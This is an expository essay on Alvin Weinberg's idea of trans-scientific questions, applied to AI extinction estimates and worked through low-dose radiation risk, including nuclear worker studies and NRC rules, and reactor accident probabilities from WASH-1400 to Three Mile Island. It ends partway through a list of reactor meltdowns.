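# Trans-scientific questions and the limits of scientific authority on AI catastrophe

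## What Weinberg meant by a trans-scientific question

A trans-scientific question is a question of fact that can be stated in scientific terms but that science cannot answer. The American nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg proposed the name in *Science and trans-science* (1972), a paper in the journal *Minerva*, while he was director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. His main examples were the harm done by very small doses of radiation and the chance of a catastrophic accident at a nuclear reactor. Oak Ridge worked in both areas, designing reactors and studying the effects of radiation on living things in its large biology division. The idea is now relevant to AI because some AI researchers state probabilities that AI will cause human extinction, and governments have to decide how much weight to give those numbers.

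Weinberg wrote at a time of growing public worry about nuclear power. The sociologist Gil Eyal points out in *Trans-science as a vocation* (2019) that American reforms such as the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 also sought to give citizens more say in technical decisions. The usual account of such decisions was that scientists supplied the means and politicians chose the ends. For example, Americans were then debating the supersonic transport, an airliner that would fly faster than sound. Scientists would report whether it caused extra skin cancer, and politicians would decide whether to build it.

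Weinberg thought this too simple even where the science is clear, because ends and means cannot be fully separated. Scientists need to analyse the side effects of a political goal, and people need to judge the consequences of a technical means morally. But he spent only a paragraph on this objection, and his main subject was a different problem, in which a politician asks a scientist a proper factual question that the scientist cannot answer.

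Eyal shows what was new in Weinberg's idea by comparing it with the German sociologist Max Weber's 1918 lecture "Science as a Vocation." Weber held that science can settle questions of fact but not of value, so scientists can tell people what they are able to do but not what they ought to do. Weinberg argued that scientists can lack authority even on some questions of fact.

### The definition and its parts

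Weinberg calls questions trans-scientific if they are ones which "can be asked of science and yet which cannot be answered by science". He adds that they are questions of fact and can be stated in scientific language.

A question of fact has an answer whether or not anyone finds it, and nobody's preferences change that answer. For example, a given dose of radiation either raises the rate of mutations in mice or it doesn't. Scientific language means terms that scientists already define and measure, such as doses, mutation rates or failures per reactor per year. Because trans-scientific questions use these terms, their answers can mislead. They come in the same units as laboratory results, and a listener can't tell from the number alone whether it came from an experiment.

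"Unanswerable by science" is the hardest part of the definition to interpret. Later in the paper, Weinberg applies a looser test than the phrase suggests. A question passes if existing knowledge does not settle it and neither would any research that scientists could do reasonably quickly and without disproportionate expense. Under that test, a question can stop being trans-scientific when an experiment gets cheaper, or become trans-scientific when someone needs the answer before the research could be done.

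Officials will ask scientists such questions even though science cannot answer them. Eyal reads "can be asked" in Weinberg's definition as "will be asked", because he thinks a democratic government has no legitimate way to deal with risk except by consulting experts.

### Why the answers are out of reach

Some questions are trans-scientific because answering them would take too much time or money. Weinberg calculated that a direct test of low-dose radiation would take about eight billion mice. A direct count of rare reactor accidents might require running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. With enough time and money, ordinary scientific methods would answer both questions.

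Other subjects vary too much for anyone to predict them. Physicists can compute the path of a particular object from its starting position, its velocity and the forces on it. In quantum physics they cannot do this for a single atom, but they can precisely predict how a large collection behaves, because every hydrogen atom is the same. People differ from one another and are conscious, so social scientists can at best predict how large groups behave on average. Yet policy often depends on what one person will do. Weinberg's example is the Cuban missile crisis, when President Kennedy had to estimate what the Soviet premier, Khrushchev, would do. Weinberg extended the point to events that arise from a unique combination of many people's actions. He also denied that social science would overcome this difficulty as it matured, though he offered little more than an "impression" that the limits are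 basic and did not explain why economics might be an exception.

Weinberg made this point more generally in *Science and Its Limits*, an essay from the mid-1980s. Science deals with regularities, he wrote, and tends to lose its predictive power over singular, unrepeatable events. Scientists can often explain such an event afterwards, as with the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, but they still have great difficulty predicting when one will occur.

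The last group of questions in the 1972 paper doesn't fit the paper's own definition. These questions are choices about science itself, such as whether to favour pure over applied research or how to rank one field against another. Weinberg called this the axiology of science, or its theory of value. He conceded that these choices concern "what is valuable" rather than what is true, but only in the sense that taste and morals decide them.

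But then they are not questions of fact, so the definition excludes them, and the term is more useful without them. Eyal also sets them aside and notes that Weinberg left them out of the shorter version he published in *Science* the same year.

### Engineering judgement

Engineers routinely work with such gaps. A jet engine maker can build a full-scale prototype, run it and fix what breaks, but nobody can do that for the Aswan Dam, a large bridge or a 1,000-megawatt breeder reactor, which makes new nuclear fuel as it runs. Such structures may also be in use for a hundred years, so even with a prototype, it would make little sense to wait for its weaknesses to appear before building the next one. Weinberg concluded that every advancing technology has some scientific uncertainty that nobody can fully remove.

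Engineers fill the gap with "engineering judgement", the ability to make good decisions on a fixed schedule and budget with whatever data they have. Mostly this means caution. An engineer who is unsure how a new alloy will creep (slowly deform under load) makes the parts heavier, so that they withstand the worst conditions he can imagine. The extra metal costs money, which gives him a reason to get better data.

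This procedure doesn't require a probability of failure, but the engineer must already know which changes make the design safer and be able to imagine a worst case as bad as the real one.

### Brooks's reply

Harvey Brooks, an applied physicist and a dean at Harvard, answered Weinberg in a letter to *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*. As a member of the Atomic Energy Commission's advisory body on reactor safety, Brooks had chaired what Branscomb (2014), in *Harvey Brooks*, calls "endless adversarial hearings" over a proposed plant near Detroit.

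Brooks found the distinction between science and trans-science useful but thought trans-scientific questions needed to be divided further. Some are "inherently unanswerable by the institutional mechanisms of science", while others are only "currently unanswerable" because scientific knowledge has not advanced far enough. He objected that Weinberg's examples mix the two.

If the ignorance is temporary, research is worth paying for, a government may have reason to wait for it, and scientists who cannot answer today may speak with full authority in ten years. Waiting doesn't help if the ignorance is permanent, so whoever has to decide needs a way to do so without the answer. A regulator who mistakes a permanent gap in knowledge for a temporary one will commission study after study. Regulators can also make the opposite mistake and leave to opinion something that an experiment could have settled.

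The original examples are hard to sort by Brooks's test. The number of mice needed follows from statistics, so no discovery in biology will reduce it. But biologists who understood exactly how radiation damages a cell might not need the mice. How a single political leader will behave seems a better example of an inherently unanswerable question, if Weinberg was right about people.

Weinberg later gave some ground. In *Science and Its Limits*, he wrote "Clearly we cannot say" about when an event is so rare that predicting it lies forever outside science. He added that the boundary is fuzzy and may recede towards rarer events as science progresses. In the same essay he redrew the line, so that science covers what is deterministic or has a precisely known probability, and trans-science covers events "whose probability of occurrence is itself highly uncertain". High uncertainty is a matter of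 degree and can shrink, so the fact that nobody has answered a question is no evidence that nobody ever will. Calling the question inherently unanswerable requires a further argument about why the usual methods must fail.

### Unsolved questions and moral questions

A scientific question can look trans-scientific while experts are still arguing about it. In the early 1970s, small-scale experiments at Idaho Falls cast doubt on the emergency core cooling system, the backup for when a reactor's regular cooling fails to get water to the hot core. Other experts challenged the experiments, and the dispute reached public hearings before scientists had resolved it. Weinberg still considered the question scientific because further experiments and analysis could settle it.

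Weinberg considered it a trans-scientific question whether all the safety rods in a reactor, which shut down the chain reaction, could ever fail at once. Everyone who had studied it agreed that the chance was extremely small. Some called the event "incredible" and others would not, and nobody had a way to decide between them. Public disagreement among experts is therefore a poor guide to whether a question is trans-scientific. A better test is whether anyone can describe feasible research that would settle it.

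Moral questions remain even when the facts are known. Weinberg held that the evidence linking increased sunlight to skin cancer was unequivocal, and that the effect of the supersonic transport's exhaust on the ozone layer was partly a scientific question and partly a trans-scientific one. Deciding whether to go ahead with the aircraft on the available evidence was a separate question, because it meant weighing the aircraft against other uses of the money, and no experiment could measure how much faster travel is worth a case of skin cancer.

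### The question about AI

The question is whether AI will cause human extinction by some date, but people ask about several different outcomes, often under the same name.

Extinction means that no humans are alive. Catastrophe is a broader term that includes events that kill a great many people or bring down civilisation but leave survivors. If catastrophe includes extinction, nobody can consistently give extinction a higher probability than catastrophe.

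Loss of control is about who can steer or stop AI systems, but definitions differ in how severe the loss must be. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025), describes humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Under the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". A company's inability to shut down one faulty model for an afternoon might meet the European definition but would fall well short of the report's.

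Even a permanent loss of control need not end in extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) lists outcomes ranging from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), enough disruption could cause humans to lose control even if no AI took charge. The paper also criticises much of the literature for never defining control. Extinction could also happen without a loss of control in this sense, if somebody used an obedient system to build a weapon. An estimate of the probability of loss of control therefore can't be used as an estimate of the probability of extinction, or vice versa.

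The informal term p(doom), short for "probability of doom", refers to a person's own probability of an AI catastrophe. Different people use "doom" to mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or permanent loss of human control. Two people with identical views about the future could report 5 per cent and 30 per cent because one of them had only extinction in mind.

Any such figure is a subjective probability. It expresses how strongly someone believes something, whether or not data or a tested model supports that belief. A person who gives 10 per cent is about as confident of the event as of drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. Other probabilities come from counting past events. Weinberg remarked that forecasters in the mid-1980s could predict very well how many people would die in car accidents in 1986, but could not predict serious reactor accidents nearly as reliably. Without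 operating experience, he wrote, "one is left with rather subjective judgments".

There are still rules for handling such numbers, and the best known is Bayes' theorem. Under it, a person revises a belief by multiplying their starting odds by how many times likelier the new evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. Eyal finds this almost identical to Weinberg's engineering judgement, because both combine experts' existing assumptions with incomplete data. The likeness is limited, though, because an engineer who thickens a beam has not revised a belief.

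The theorem also doesn't determine the starting probability. Suppose one person begins at 1 per cent for AI extinction and another at 50 per cent, and both then see evidence that is twice as likely if extinction is coming as if it is not. The first moves to about 2 per cent and the second to about 67 per cent. Both have done the arithmetic correctly. A long run of informative evidence would bring their estimates together, but this one piece has widened the gap from 49 percentage points to about 65.

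According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly. Measuring that spread with a survey is ordinary social science of the kind Weinberg thought feasible, because it describes a large group. The survey would establish what the experts believe about AI, but not which of them is right.

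## Low-dose radiation, an effect too small to measure

Weinberg's mouse example came from a question about safety limits. Around 1970, American standards allowed groups of people near a nuclear installation to receive an average of up to 170 millirems of radiation a year. (A millirem is a thousandth of a rem, a unit that measures radiation dose by its biological effect.) Weinberg took a round figure of 150 millirems and asked how anyone could find out whether a dose that small causes mutations in mice.

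Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the spontaneous mutation rate. For X-rays a roentgen is roughly a rem, so 150 millirems is one two-hundredth of that dose. If the mutation rate rises linearly with dose, 150 millirems should increase it by half a per cent. Detecting that increase at the 95 per cent confidence level requires Weinberg's 8 billion mice. At 60 per cent, he wrote, the number falls to 195 million. He didn't show his working, but a textbook calculation gives almost the same figures.

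### Where eight billion mice come from

Suppose an experimenter has N mice and irradiates half of them. Let p be the share of unexposed mice that carry a new mutation, and r the relative increase that the radiation causes, here 0.005. About Np/2 of the unexposed mice and Np(1 + r)/2 of the irradiated mice will carry a new mutation, an expected excess of Npr/2.

Both counts also vary by chance. For rare events, the variance of a count is about equal to its average, so the difference between the two halves has a standard deviation of about √(Np). To count as a detection, the excess has to be at least z standard deviations, where z depends on the confidence level. Setting Npr/2 equal to z√(Np) and solving for N gives:

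N = 4z² / (p r²)

The number of mice needed is therefore inversely proportional to the mutation rate and to the square of the effect size. Halving the dose halves r and quadruples N, so a test of 75 millirems would need 32 billion mice.

The formula also shows that Weinberg had in mind a test that looks only for an increase. For that test, z is 1.645 at 95 per cent confidence and 0.253 at 60 per cent. The ratio of their squares is 42, close to the ratio of 41 between Weinberg's two figures. A test that looked for a change in either direction would give a ratio of about 5. The smaller experiment would be nearly worthless, because at 60 per cent confidence, harmless radiation would appear harmful four times in ten.

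Even with 8 billion mice, the experiment would miss a real effect half the time, because the expected excess would be exactly at the detection threshold. Detecting it nine times in ten would take about 25 billion mice.

In a footnote, Weinberg considered testing a dose of five rems, roughly what a woman might receive over all her child-bearing years. This would take only about 10 million mice. But giving the dose all at once may not have the same effect as spreading it over decades, and applying the result to humans raises serious difficulties.

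He also mentioned indirect evidence that the effect of X-rays at low doses follows the square of the dose. A curve of that shape can fit the doubling at 30 roentgens as well as a straight line does, but on that curve 150 millirems would raise the mutation rate by only 0.0025 per cent, 200 times less than on the straight line.

### Why nobody can prove a dose harmless

If someone ran the experiment with 8 billion mice and found no excess, that would be evidence against an increase of half a per cent, but the experiment could easily have missed an increase of a tenth of a per cent. Testing for that smaller increase would take 25 times as many mice and would leave still smaller effects untested. Weinberg concluded that no finite experiment can prove any environmental factor totally harmless. The same limit applies to tests in which an AI system never fails.

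Regulators have to set limits anyway, so they assume a shape for the part of the dose-response curve that nobody can measure. They usually use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes harm is proportional to dose all the way down to zero. Its slope comes mainly from data on survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan, many of whom received large doses in an instant.

There are several alternatives to the straight line. Under a threshold model, doses below some level do no harm. Supporters of hormesis think low doses are good for people. The true curve could also be steeper at low doses than at high ones, in which case the straight line would understate the harm.

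The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, acknowledged this when it last overhauled its radiation rules in 1991. It wrote that the risk of cancer at very low doses, and the proportionality of that risk to dose, "are not firmly established". It adopted the linear model as a matter of policy because it had no convincing evidence of a threshold.

### Gofman and Tamplin

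Scientists were less candid in the dispute Weinberg had watched. John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, of the Livermore laboratory in California, argued that the permitted doses were far too high. Most nuclear scientists disagreed, and the debate became acrimonious. Weinberg complained that neither side was quite willing to say the question couldn't be resolved. He thought this was hard to admit for a scientist with a position or status to maintain. If everyone had admitted it at the start, he wrote, people could have dealt with the matter on moral or aesthetic grounds.

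This is a fair complaint about confident claims on either side, since nobody had data at the doses in question. But it is still a scientific statement to say that a given limit would lead to a certain number of deaths if harm is proportional to dose, and Weinberg's half a per cent is a claim of this kind. People who judge a limit on moral grounds also need some idea of how many deaths it might cause.

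The dispute became less urgent when engineers cut reactor emissions to a hundredth or less of the original limit. Calling it "unresolvable" turned out to be too strong. Anyone who received 170 millirems every year for 30 years would accumulate about 5 rems, which for X-rays and gamma rays is about 50 milligrays in the units scientists now usually use. Researchers can study doses of that size directly in people.

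### What nuclear workers' records show

Nuclear workers wear badges that measure their exposure, and death registries record what they die of. The International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS) combines these records for France, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its main update, *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers* (Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues, 2023), covers 309,932 workers followed for an average of almost 35 years. By the end, 103,553 had died, 28,089 of them from solid cancers, which exclude leukaemia and other blood cancers. Workers with any estimated dose received an average of about 21 milligrays over their careers.

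A study of a few hundred thousand workers can be informative, even though the mouse experiment would need billions of animals, because p and r are both larger for the workers. About 9 per cent of the workers died of solid cancer, whereas Weinberg's figures imply a mutation in only about 5 mice per 100,000. The average worker's dose was also about 14 times the 150 millirems in the mouse example.

Richardson and colleagues found that the death rate from solid cancer rose by 52 per cent per gray, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 27 to 77 per cent. Since the average dose was a small fraction of a gray, this means an increase of about 1 per cent for a typical worker. They then repeated the analysis using only the lower part of the dose range:

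| Cumulative dose included | Increase in solid cancer death rate per gray | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| All doses | 52% | 27% to 77% |
| 0–400 milligrays | 63% | 34% to 92% |
| 0–200 milligrays | 97% | 55% to 139% |
| 0–100 milligrays | 112% | 45% to 180% |
| 0–50 milligrays | 138% | 20% to 260% |
| 0–20 milligrays | 130% | −133% to 406% |

A 90 per cent interval leaves 5 per cent on each side, so an interval wholly above zero passes the same one-sided test that Weinberg set for his mice. The results pass this test in dose ranges down to 0 to 50 milligrays. They fail it in the lowest range, where the interval is so wide that the data are compatible with a protective effect, no effect or a harm three times the central estimate.

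The central estimates are larger in the lower dose ranges than over the full range. If that pattern is real, a straight line fitted to all the doses understates the harm from small ones, but the intervals are too wide to be sure. INWORKS also does not support many experts' assumption that radiation does less harm per unit when people receive it slowly. Its estimate is higher than the 32 per cent per sievert (for this kind of radiation, about the same as a gray) found in male bomb survivors exposed as adults, although the two are statistically compatible.

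### Objections to the worker studies

INWORKS has no records of who smoked. If workers with higher doses also smoked more, tobacco could account for some of the extra cancer. Richardson and colleagues checked this indirectly in two ways. When they excluded lung cancer, the increase in cancer deaths was still 46 per cent per gray. Deaths from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which smoking causes and low-dose radiation is not known to, rose by only 12 per cent per gray. The first check is more convincing, because the interval for the second runs from −43 to 68 per cent, which is wide enough to allow considerable confounding.

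The early badges were also less accurate. The increase was 20 per cent per gray among workers hired before 1958, with an interval that includes zero, and 122 per cent among those hired later. So poor early measurements did not create the overall result, and they may have hidden part of the effect. But a sixfold difference within one study is a concern, and Richardson and colleagues warn that such groups can differ in other ways, such as the time since exposure. Daniels, Bertke and colleagues (2024) examined timing in the same cohort in *Updated findings on temporal variation in radiation-effects on cancer mortality*.

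A study's result can depend heavily on one set of dose records. An earlier study of 407,391 workers in 15 countries, described in the review *Radiation-related occupational cancer and its recognition criteria in South Korea*, found that deaths from all cancers increased by 97 per cent per sievert. The result was no longer statistically significant once researchers left out the Canadian workers, whose doses were uncertain. The INWORKS estimate is more robust, staying above zero whichever country is left out, though without the British workers the interval starts at just 4 per cent.

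Studies of other cohorts have found smaller effects. *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure* (Haylock, Gillies and colleagues, 2018) found an increase of 28 per cent per sievert among 167,003 British workers, with an interval of 6 to 53 per cent. Many of those workers are also in INWORKS, so the two results are not independent. The estimate for the Soviet plutonium works at Mayak, where early doses were high and poorly measured, was a quarter to a third of the INWORKS estimate.

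These disagreements are mostly about the size of the effect. The evidence now favours the view that a few tens of milligrays, spread over a career, slightly raise the risk of dying from cancer. Better dose records or smoking histories could still overturn that conclusion, which makes it an ordinary scientific claim.

### What is still extrapolation

The 150 millirems in Weinberg's example is about 1.5 milligrays, a thirtieth of the lowest dose range in which INWORKS finds a clear effect. Detecting an effect at that dose would take about 1,100 times as much data under the square rule, or more than 300 million workers.

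Even that many workers would probably not be enough. At 1.5 milligrays, the main INWORKS estimate implies that cancer deaths would rise by less than 0.1 per cent. A slight difference in smoking between the groups could produce a larger change, and that kind of error doesn't shrink as a study grows. Experimenters can avoid this error by randomly assigning doses to mice, but they then have to extrapolate from mice to people. Studies of cancer deaths also don't answer Weinberg's original question, which was about mutations.

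Biology might offer a way around the counting problem, which would make the ignorance only temporary in Brooks's sense. NRC staff reasoned in 2012 that a threshold could exist only if cells repaired all the damage from low doses, or if a single track of radiation could do no harm. They thought this unlikely. Researchers have since learned more about how cells repair DNA and adapt to small doses, but the NRC still finds no alternative to the linear model with enough scientific support to use in regulation.

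The gap matters because small doses can reach many people. Suppose a million people each receive 1 milligray. At the American rate of 20 per cent, about 200,000 of them would die of solid cancer anyway. Applying the INWORKS slope to that rate gives roughly 100 more deaths, but chance alone would typically move the total by about 400, so nobody could find the extra deaths in the statistics. If there is a threshold above 1 milligray, they would not occur at all.

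### The American rules since 2025

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider the linear model and the ALARA principle. ALARA requires nuclear plants, hospitals and other users of radioactive material to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are within the legal limits. Zhang (2026) reports in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* that the order described both as lacking a "sound scientific basis". The order also asked the agency to consider fixed limits instead.

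The NRC published its answer in July 2026 as a proposed rule. It kept the linear model and rejected a threshold below which cancer risk disappears, because scientists have not agreed on one. It also cited a 2020 analysis that concluded that a threshold, if one exists, is no higher than 1 rem. The proposal keeps the annual dose limit for workers at 5 rems.

But the NRC did propose to abolish ALARA, arguing that companies had come to treat "reasonably achievable" as "possible" and were spending heavily to avoid tiny doses. Employers would instead have to take set steps as doses rise, such as training workers above 0.1 rem a year and monitoring them individually above 0.5 rem. Below the legal limit, they could decline further protection by showing that it costs too much. Zhang notes that the NRC's example of a reasonable cost is $5,200 per person-rem (one rem to one person, or a tenth of a rem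 to each of ten people). McDermott (2026) reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* that, as of July, the agency expected to finish the rule in the coming months.

A price per unit of dose makes sense only if every unit does some harm, so the new approach still relies on the linear model. In the example of a million people, the total dose is 100,000 person-rems. Avoiding it at the NRC's price would cost $520 million, or about $5 million for each death the model predicts. Whether that is too much to pay is a question about values.

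Both sides of the public argument have repeated the fault Weinberg saw in the Gofman and Tamplin affair. The executive order dismissed a model that fits the available data reasonably well. On the other side, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, declared in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) that no level of exposure is safe. Nobody has shown this for the smallest doses.

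The NRC was more careful and acknowledged that, at low doses, the margin of error includes zero harm. But it treated this uncertainty mainly as a reason to think existing practice is too cautious. The same uncertainty also allows for greater harm, and the low-dose estimates from INWORKS suggest that the linear model could understate the risk.

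## Reactor meltdowns, accidents too rare to count

Weinberg's other main example was the chance of a catastrophic accident at a nuclear reactor. The greatest danger is a loss of cooling. Radioactive decay keeps heating the reactor's core after the chain reaction stops, so without water the core can melt and release radioactive material. In 1972, large commercial reactors had not been running long enough for anyone to count meltdowns. Pumps, valves and switches fail much more often, and engineers hoped to estimate the chance of a meltdown from those failures.

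They call this method probabilistic risk assessment. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) describe it in the NRC guide *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* as a way to answer three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be.

### From a broken pump to a meltdown

An analyst starts with a disturbance, such as a power cut, and works forward through the safety systems that should respond. The path splits at each system, depending on whether it works. The resulting diagram is an event tree, and some of its branches end in a damaged core. To find out how likely a system is to fail, the analyst draws a fault tree, which works backwards from the failure to the broken parts or human mistakes that could cause it.

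If any one of several faults would stop a system, the analyst adds their probabilities, which is accurate enough when they are small. If the system stops only when several parts fail together, the analyst multiplies the probabilities, assuming the failures are independent.

Here is an example with invented figures. A plant loses its outside electricity supply once in 20 years, or 0.05 times a year. Two diesel generators stand ready to run the cooling pumps. A generator won't start if its battery is flat (probability 0.004), its fuel pump sticks (0.003) or a mechanic has left it disconnected (0.003). These add up to 0.01, so both generators fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The core will then overheat unless someone restores the power within a few hours, and one time in ten nobody manages it. The rate of core damage by this route is:

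0.05 × 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.0000005 per year

That is once in two million reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). The analyst does the same for the other routes to core damage and adds up the results. Plant staff could check every input within a few decades, but nobody could verify the total by observing the plant.

### One flood, two generators

Now suppose both generators stand in the same basement. Once in 10,000 years, a flood cuts off the outside electricity and fills the basement. If the chance of restoring power in time is the same as before, the flood adds 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.00001 per year, or one in 100,000 reactor-years. This is 20 times the rate from the original route. A third generator in the basement would reduce the original rate a hundredfold but would not reduce the rate from the flood.

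The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had 13 backup diesel generators. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, supposes that each had a one in ten chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others. Twelve would then fail together roughly once in 100 billion years. In March 2011 a single tsunami disabled twelve of them, an example of what engineers call a common cause failure.

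No competent analyst would multiply the probabilities like that for generators in the path of a tsunami. But the analyst has to think of the tsunami first, and then estimate how often one that large occurs.

### Weinberg's two objections

Weinberg described this kind of calculation in 1972 and called the results "obviously suspect", partly because they were so small. He gave a typical figure of one catastrophic accident in ten million reactor-years, which nobody could check by operating reactors. Even his imaginary test, with 1,000 reactors running for 10,000 years, would not be enough to check it. If the figure were right, the test would produce one accident on average, with a 37 per cent chance of none. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate was no higher, the operators would have to run all 1,000 reactors for 30,000 years without an accident.

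Some calculated probabilities need no test, so this objection isn't decisive on its own. We can know that a symmetrical coin has an even chance of landing heads without tossing it. A reactor is different because, as Weinberg also objected, nobody can prove that the analyst has listed every way it could fail. If the rest of the calculation is right, each omission makes the calculated probability too low, and the analyst can't tell by how much.

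Analysts have missed large risks. They used to concentrate on reactors running at full power, since a reactor that is shut down or running at low power seems safer. Around 1990, a French study found that under some conditions the rate of core damage in those states could be comparable to the rate at full power. Siu and colleagues report that the NRC then commissioned its own studies, and that regulators around the world now accept the need to analyse these states.

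If these accidents were more common, experience would soon expose such gaps, but it can't be relied on to do so when the estimated rate is one in ten million reactor-years. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the calculation may be far larger than the calculated probability of an accident.

### Could all the safety rods fail?

Unlike Weinberg's trans-scientific question about the safety rods, the question of what would happen if they all failed is scientific. If every rod in a boiling water reactor failed just as the turbine shut down, a catastrophe would follow unless the plant had some further protection. The physics was clear, and experts agreed on it.

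Their estimates of the chance of such a failure differed more than he suggested. Wellock (2021) recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that General Electric, which built such reactors, put the chance of a failed shutdown below one in 400 trillion. Staff at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, preferred one in 1,000. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, called the company's figure "nonsense".

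Much of the disagreement was about common causes. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety committee, pointed out that an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect could disable all the backups together. A manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany.

Such cases made the question partly answerable without a catastrophe. NRC staff later based an estimate on one German case, in which a test had shown that a reactor's shutdown system was not working. One failure in 659 reactor-years of experience is a rate of 1.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. If operators test the system every month, a fault will go unnoticed for about two weeks on average, so the chance that the system is out of order when it is needed is about 6 in 100,000. An estimate from a single event could easily be several times too high or too low, but this one is hard to reconcile with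 one in 400 trillion.

Calling an accident incredible also had practical effects. Weinberg noted that Soviet engineers had until recently built pressurised water reactors without a containment shell, the strong outer building that holds in radioactive material, because they thought the accident it was meant for could not happen. In America, according to Wellock, an industry body argued that research into extreme accidents was unnecessary because "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur".

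### Guesses before 1975

The AEC had wanted a probability for years. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated the consequences of a very bad accident in a report called WASH-740. If a reactor suddenly lost its coolant, and both the emergency cooling and the containment failed, 3,400 people could die and the damage could reach $7 billion. The AEC took its estimate of the likelihood from a poll of experts, which suggested about one in a million reactor-years. It conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know" the true figure. This is close to the idea of a trans-scientific question, which Weinberg named 15 years later.

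An attempt to update the report in the mid-1960s produced worse estimated consequences, because reactors had grown. Wellock reports that one contractor, working from very little operating data, could say only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 reactor-years. Another estimate, which combined judgement with some failure data, ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion. The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of 20 trillion. Regulatory staff considered the estimates useless, and the AEC didn't publish them.

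Until 1966, engineers had relied on the containment to hold whatever escaped from the core. That year they realised that the molten core of one of the new, larger reactors might break through it. Weinberg later recalled, in a passage Wellock quotes, that the industry could no longer call widespread damage impossible and had to argue that it was extremely improbable. AEC staff adopted an informal goal of at most one major accident per million reactor-years, and at most one per ten million for any single way one could happen, but they had no way to verify either number.

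### The Rasmussen report

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to do the calculation properly. "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Hanauer wondered. The study took about 60 people, three years and $3 million. The report, published in 1975 as WASH-1400, gave a median estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years.

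The study's summary for the public was much more confident than the data allowed. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, a television programme from early 1979, reported the main finding that a serious nuclear accident was about as likely as a meteor hitting a city. The industry and its supporters cited the study widely, including in the debate over a law that limited companies' liability for accidents.

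Congressman Morris Udall asked for a review, and the NRC, which had taken over regulation from the AEC, appointed a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) concluded that event trees and fault trees were sound and that the NRC should use them more. They couldn't tell whether Rasmussen's probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that his team had "greatly understated" the uncertainty.

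Rasmussen's team gave operators no credit for improvising during an emergency, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, which pushed the estimate up. Poor treatment of common causes may have pushed it down. The team also studied only two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others without adding any uncertainty for the differences between them.

The team's estimate of the chance that three neighbouring control rods would all fail, for example, could depend heavily on an arbitrary choice. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods failed independently, all three would fail once in a trillion attempts. But if one failure in a hundred had a cause that affected all three, they would fail together once in a million attempts (0.01 × 0.0001).

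Rasmussen's team took the geometric mean of one in a trillion and one in a million, which is one in a billion. The ordinary average would have been one in two million, 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". They recommended giving only upper and lower bounds when the data are this poor.

The reviewers were less worried about subjective probabilities. They argued that experienced people can judge odds well, and that betting odds at racecourses closely match the results over the long run. But Rasmussen's experts had judged only individual steps, usually ones they knew from experience, and nobody had supplied a subjective probability for a core melt as a whole. The reviewers advised extra caution about events nobody had any experience of, such as a reactor's pressure vessel bursting.

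The group disagreed about whether the analysis had missed any important routes to a meltdown. Nobody had found a new one since 1975, and some members concluded that any missing routes would multiply the risk by a small factor at most. Others had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience had already established.

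EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, had examined the same study and thought Rasmussen's average was probably 12 times too high. But it agreed that his error bars were too small, by a factor of 13.

### Three Mile Island

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the report's summary. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost coolant and part of its core melted.

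The accident revived the method. According to *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Rasmussen's team had identified small coolant leaks and operator errors as major contributors to meltdown risk, and both occurred at Three Mile Island. Official inquiries called for more risk assessment, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman described it as important to licensing and research.

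The accident was some evidence that Rasmussen's estimate was too low. *Science and Its Limits* notes that the accident came after only about 700 reactor-years of experience with light-water reactors, the type he studied, which use ordinary water. At one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt by then was 3.4 per cent. Rasmussen argued that his estimate might be wrong by a factor of ten either way. At one in 2,000, the pessimistic end of that range, the chance was about 30 per cent.

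### Counting the meltdowns

By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years. Raju counts eight in which a significant amount of fuel melted:

- Saint-Laurent A-1 in France (1969)
- Three Mile Island 2 in the United States (1979)
- Saint-Laurent A-2 in France (1980)
- Chernobyl 4 in Soviet Ukraine (1986)
- Greifswald 5 in East Germany (1989)
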